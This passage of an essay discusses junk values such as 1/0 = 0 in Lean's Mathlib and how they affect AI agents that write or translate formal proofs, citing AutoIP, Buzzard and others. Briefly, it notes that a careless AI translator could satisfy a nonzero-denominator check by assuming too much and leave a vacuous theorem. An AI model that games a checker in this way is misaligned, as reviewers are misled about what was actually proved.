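Much of the argument for junk values is that they save work for people who write proofs. That matters less when an agent writes the proofs, which is why Clason and colleagues accept longer ones in AutoIP. Reading has not become easier in the same way. They point out that a reviewer must know the junk value of every function in a statement to read it correctly. So far they have personally reviewed only 25 of the 51 theorems that AutoIP states in Lean.

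Unconditional laws still help machines. When Tiwari, in *Division and Mod by 0*, asked why Rocq's integer library has a lemma that a/0 = 0, one reply was that automation can more easily use a law that holds for every value. Each extra side condition also uses more of an AI agent's computing time.

Buzzard's argument that mathematicians don't divide by zero is weaker for computer programs. Darylgolden's program searched through huge numbers of equivalent trigonometric expressions, including many that no person would write, and sometimes simplified a nonzero expression to 0. Buzzard and others correctly replied that Lean could not prove such a result, so an earlier step in the program had to be wrong. But Buzzard's advice to check each division before writing it was of little use because the program generated the divisions. A prover that searches for any acceptable proof can similarly reach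 a case that the statement's author never considered.

Benzmüller and colleagues expect that future AI systems may learn a library's conventions as neutral facts about mathematics. They also think AI could eventually help move large libraries to other foundations. Moving Mathlib would take a lot of work because the value of 1/0 is part of its definition of a field.

If division required a proof that the denominator is nonzero, Lean would reject an unguarded 1/x, which would catch some errors made by AI translators. But a careless translator could get past the error by assuming too much, and might leave a vacuous theorem instead of a false one.

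Statements can become stricter without any change to Mathlib's proofs. In Voss's thread in 2023, Buzzard described stating a theorem using a division that requires a proof that the denominator is nonzero, then discarding those proofs and proving the theorem with Mathlib's ordinary division. The statement then contains no junk values, but its proof can still use the convenient laws of ordinary division. AutoIP does something similar for its own definitions. Most of its files have access to a definition's name, type and listed properties, but not its implementation. If the listed properties don't specify the value at an undefined input, proofs in those files cannot depend on that value.
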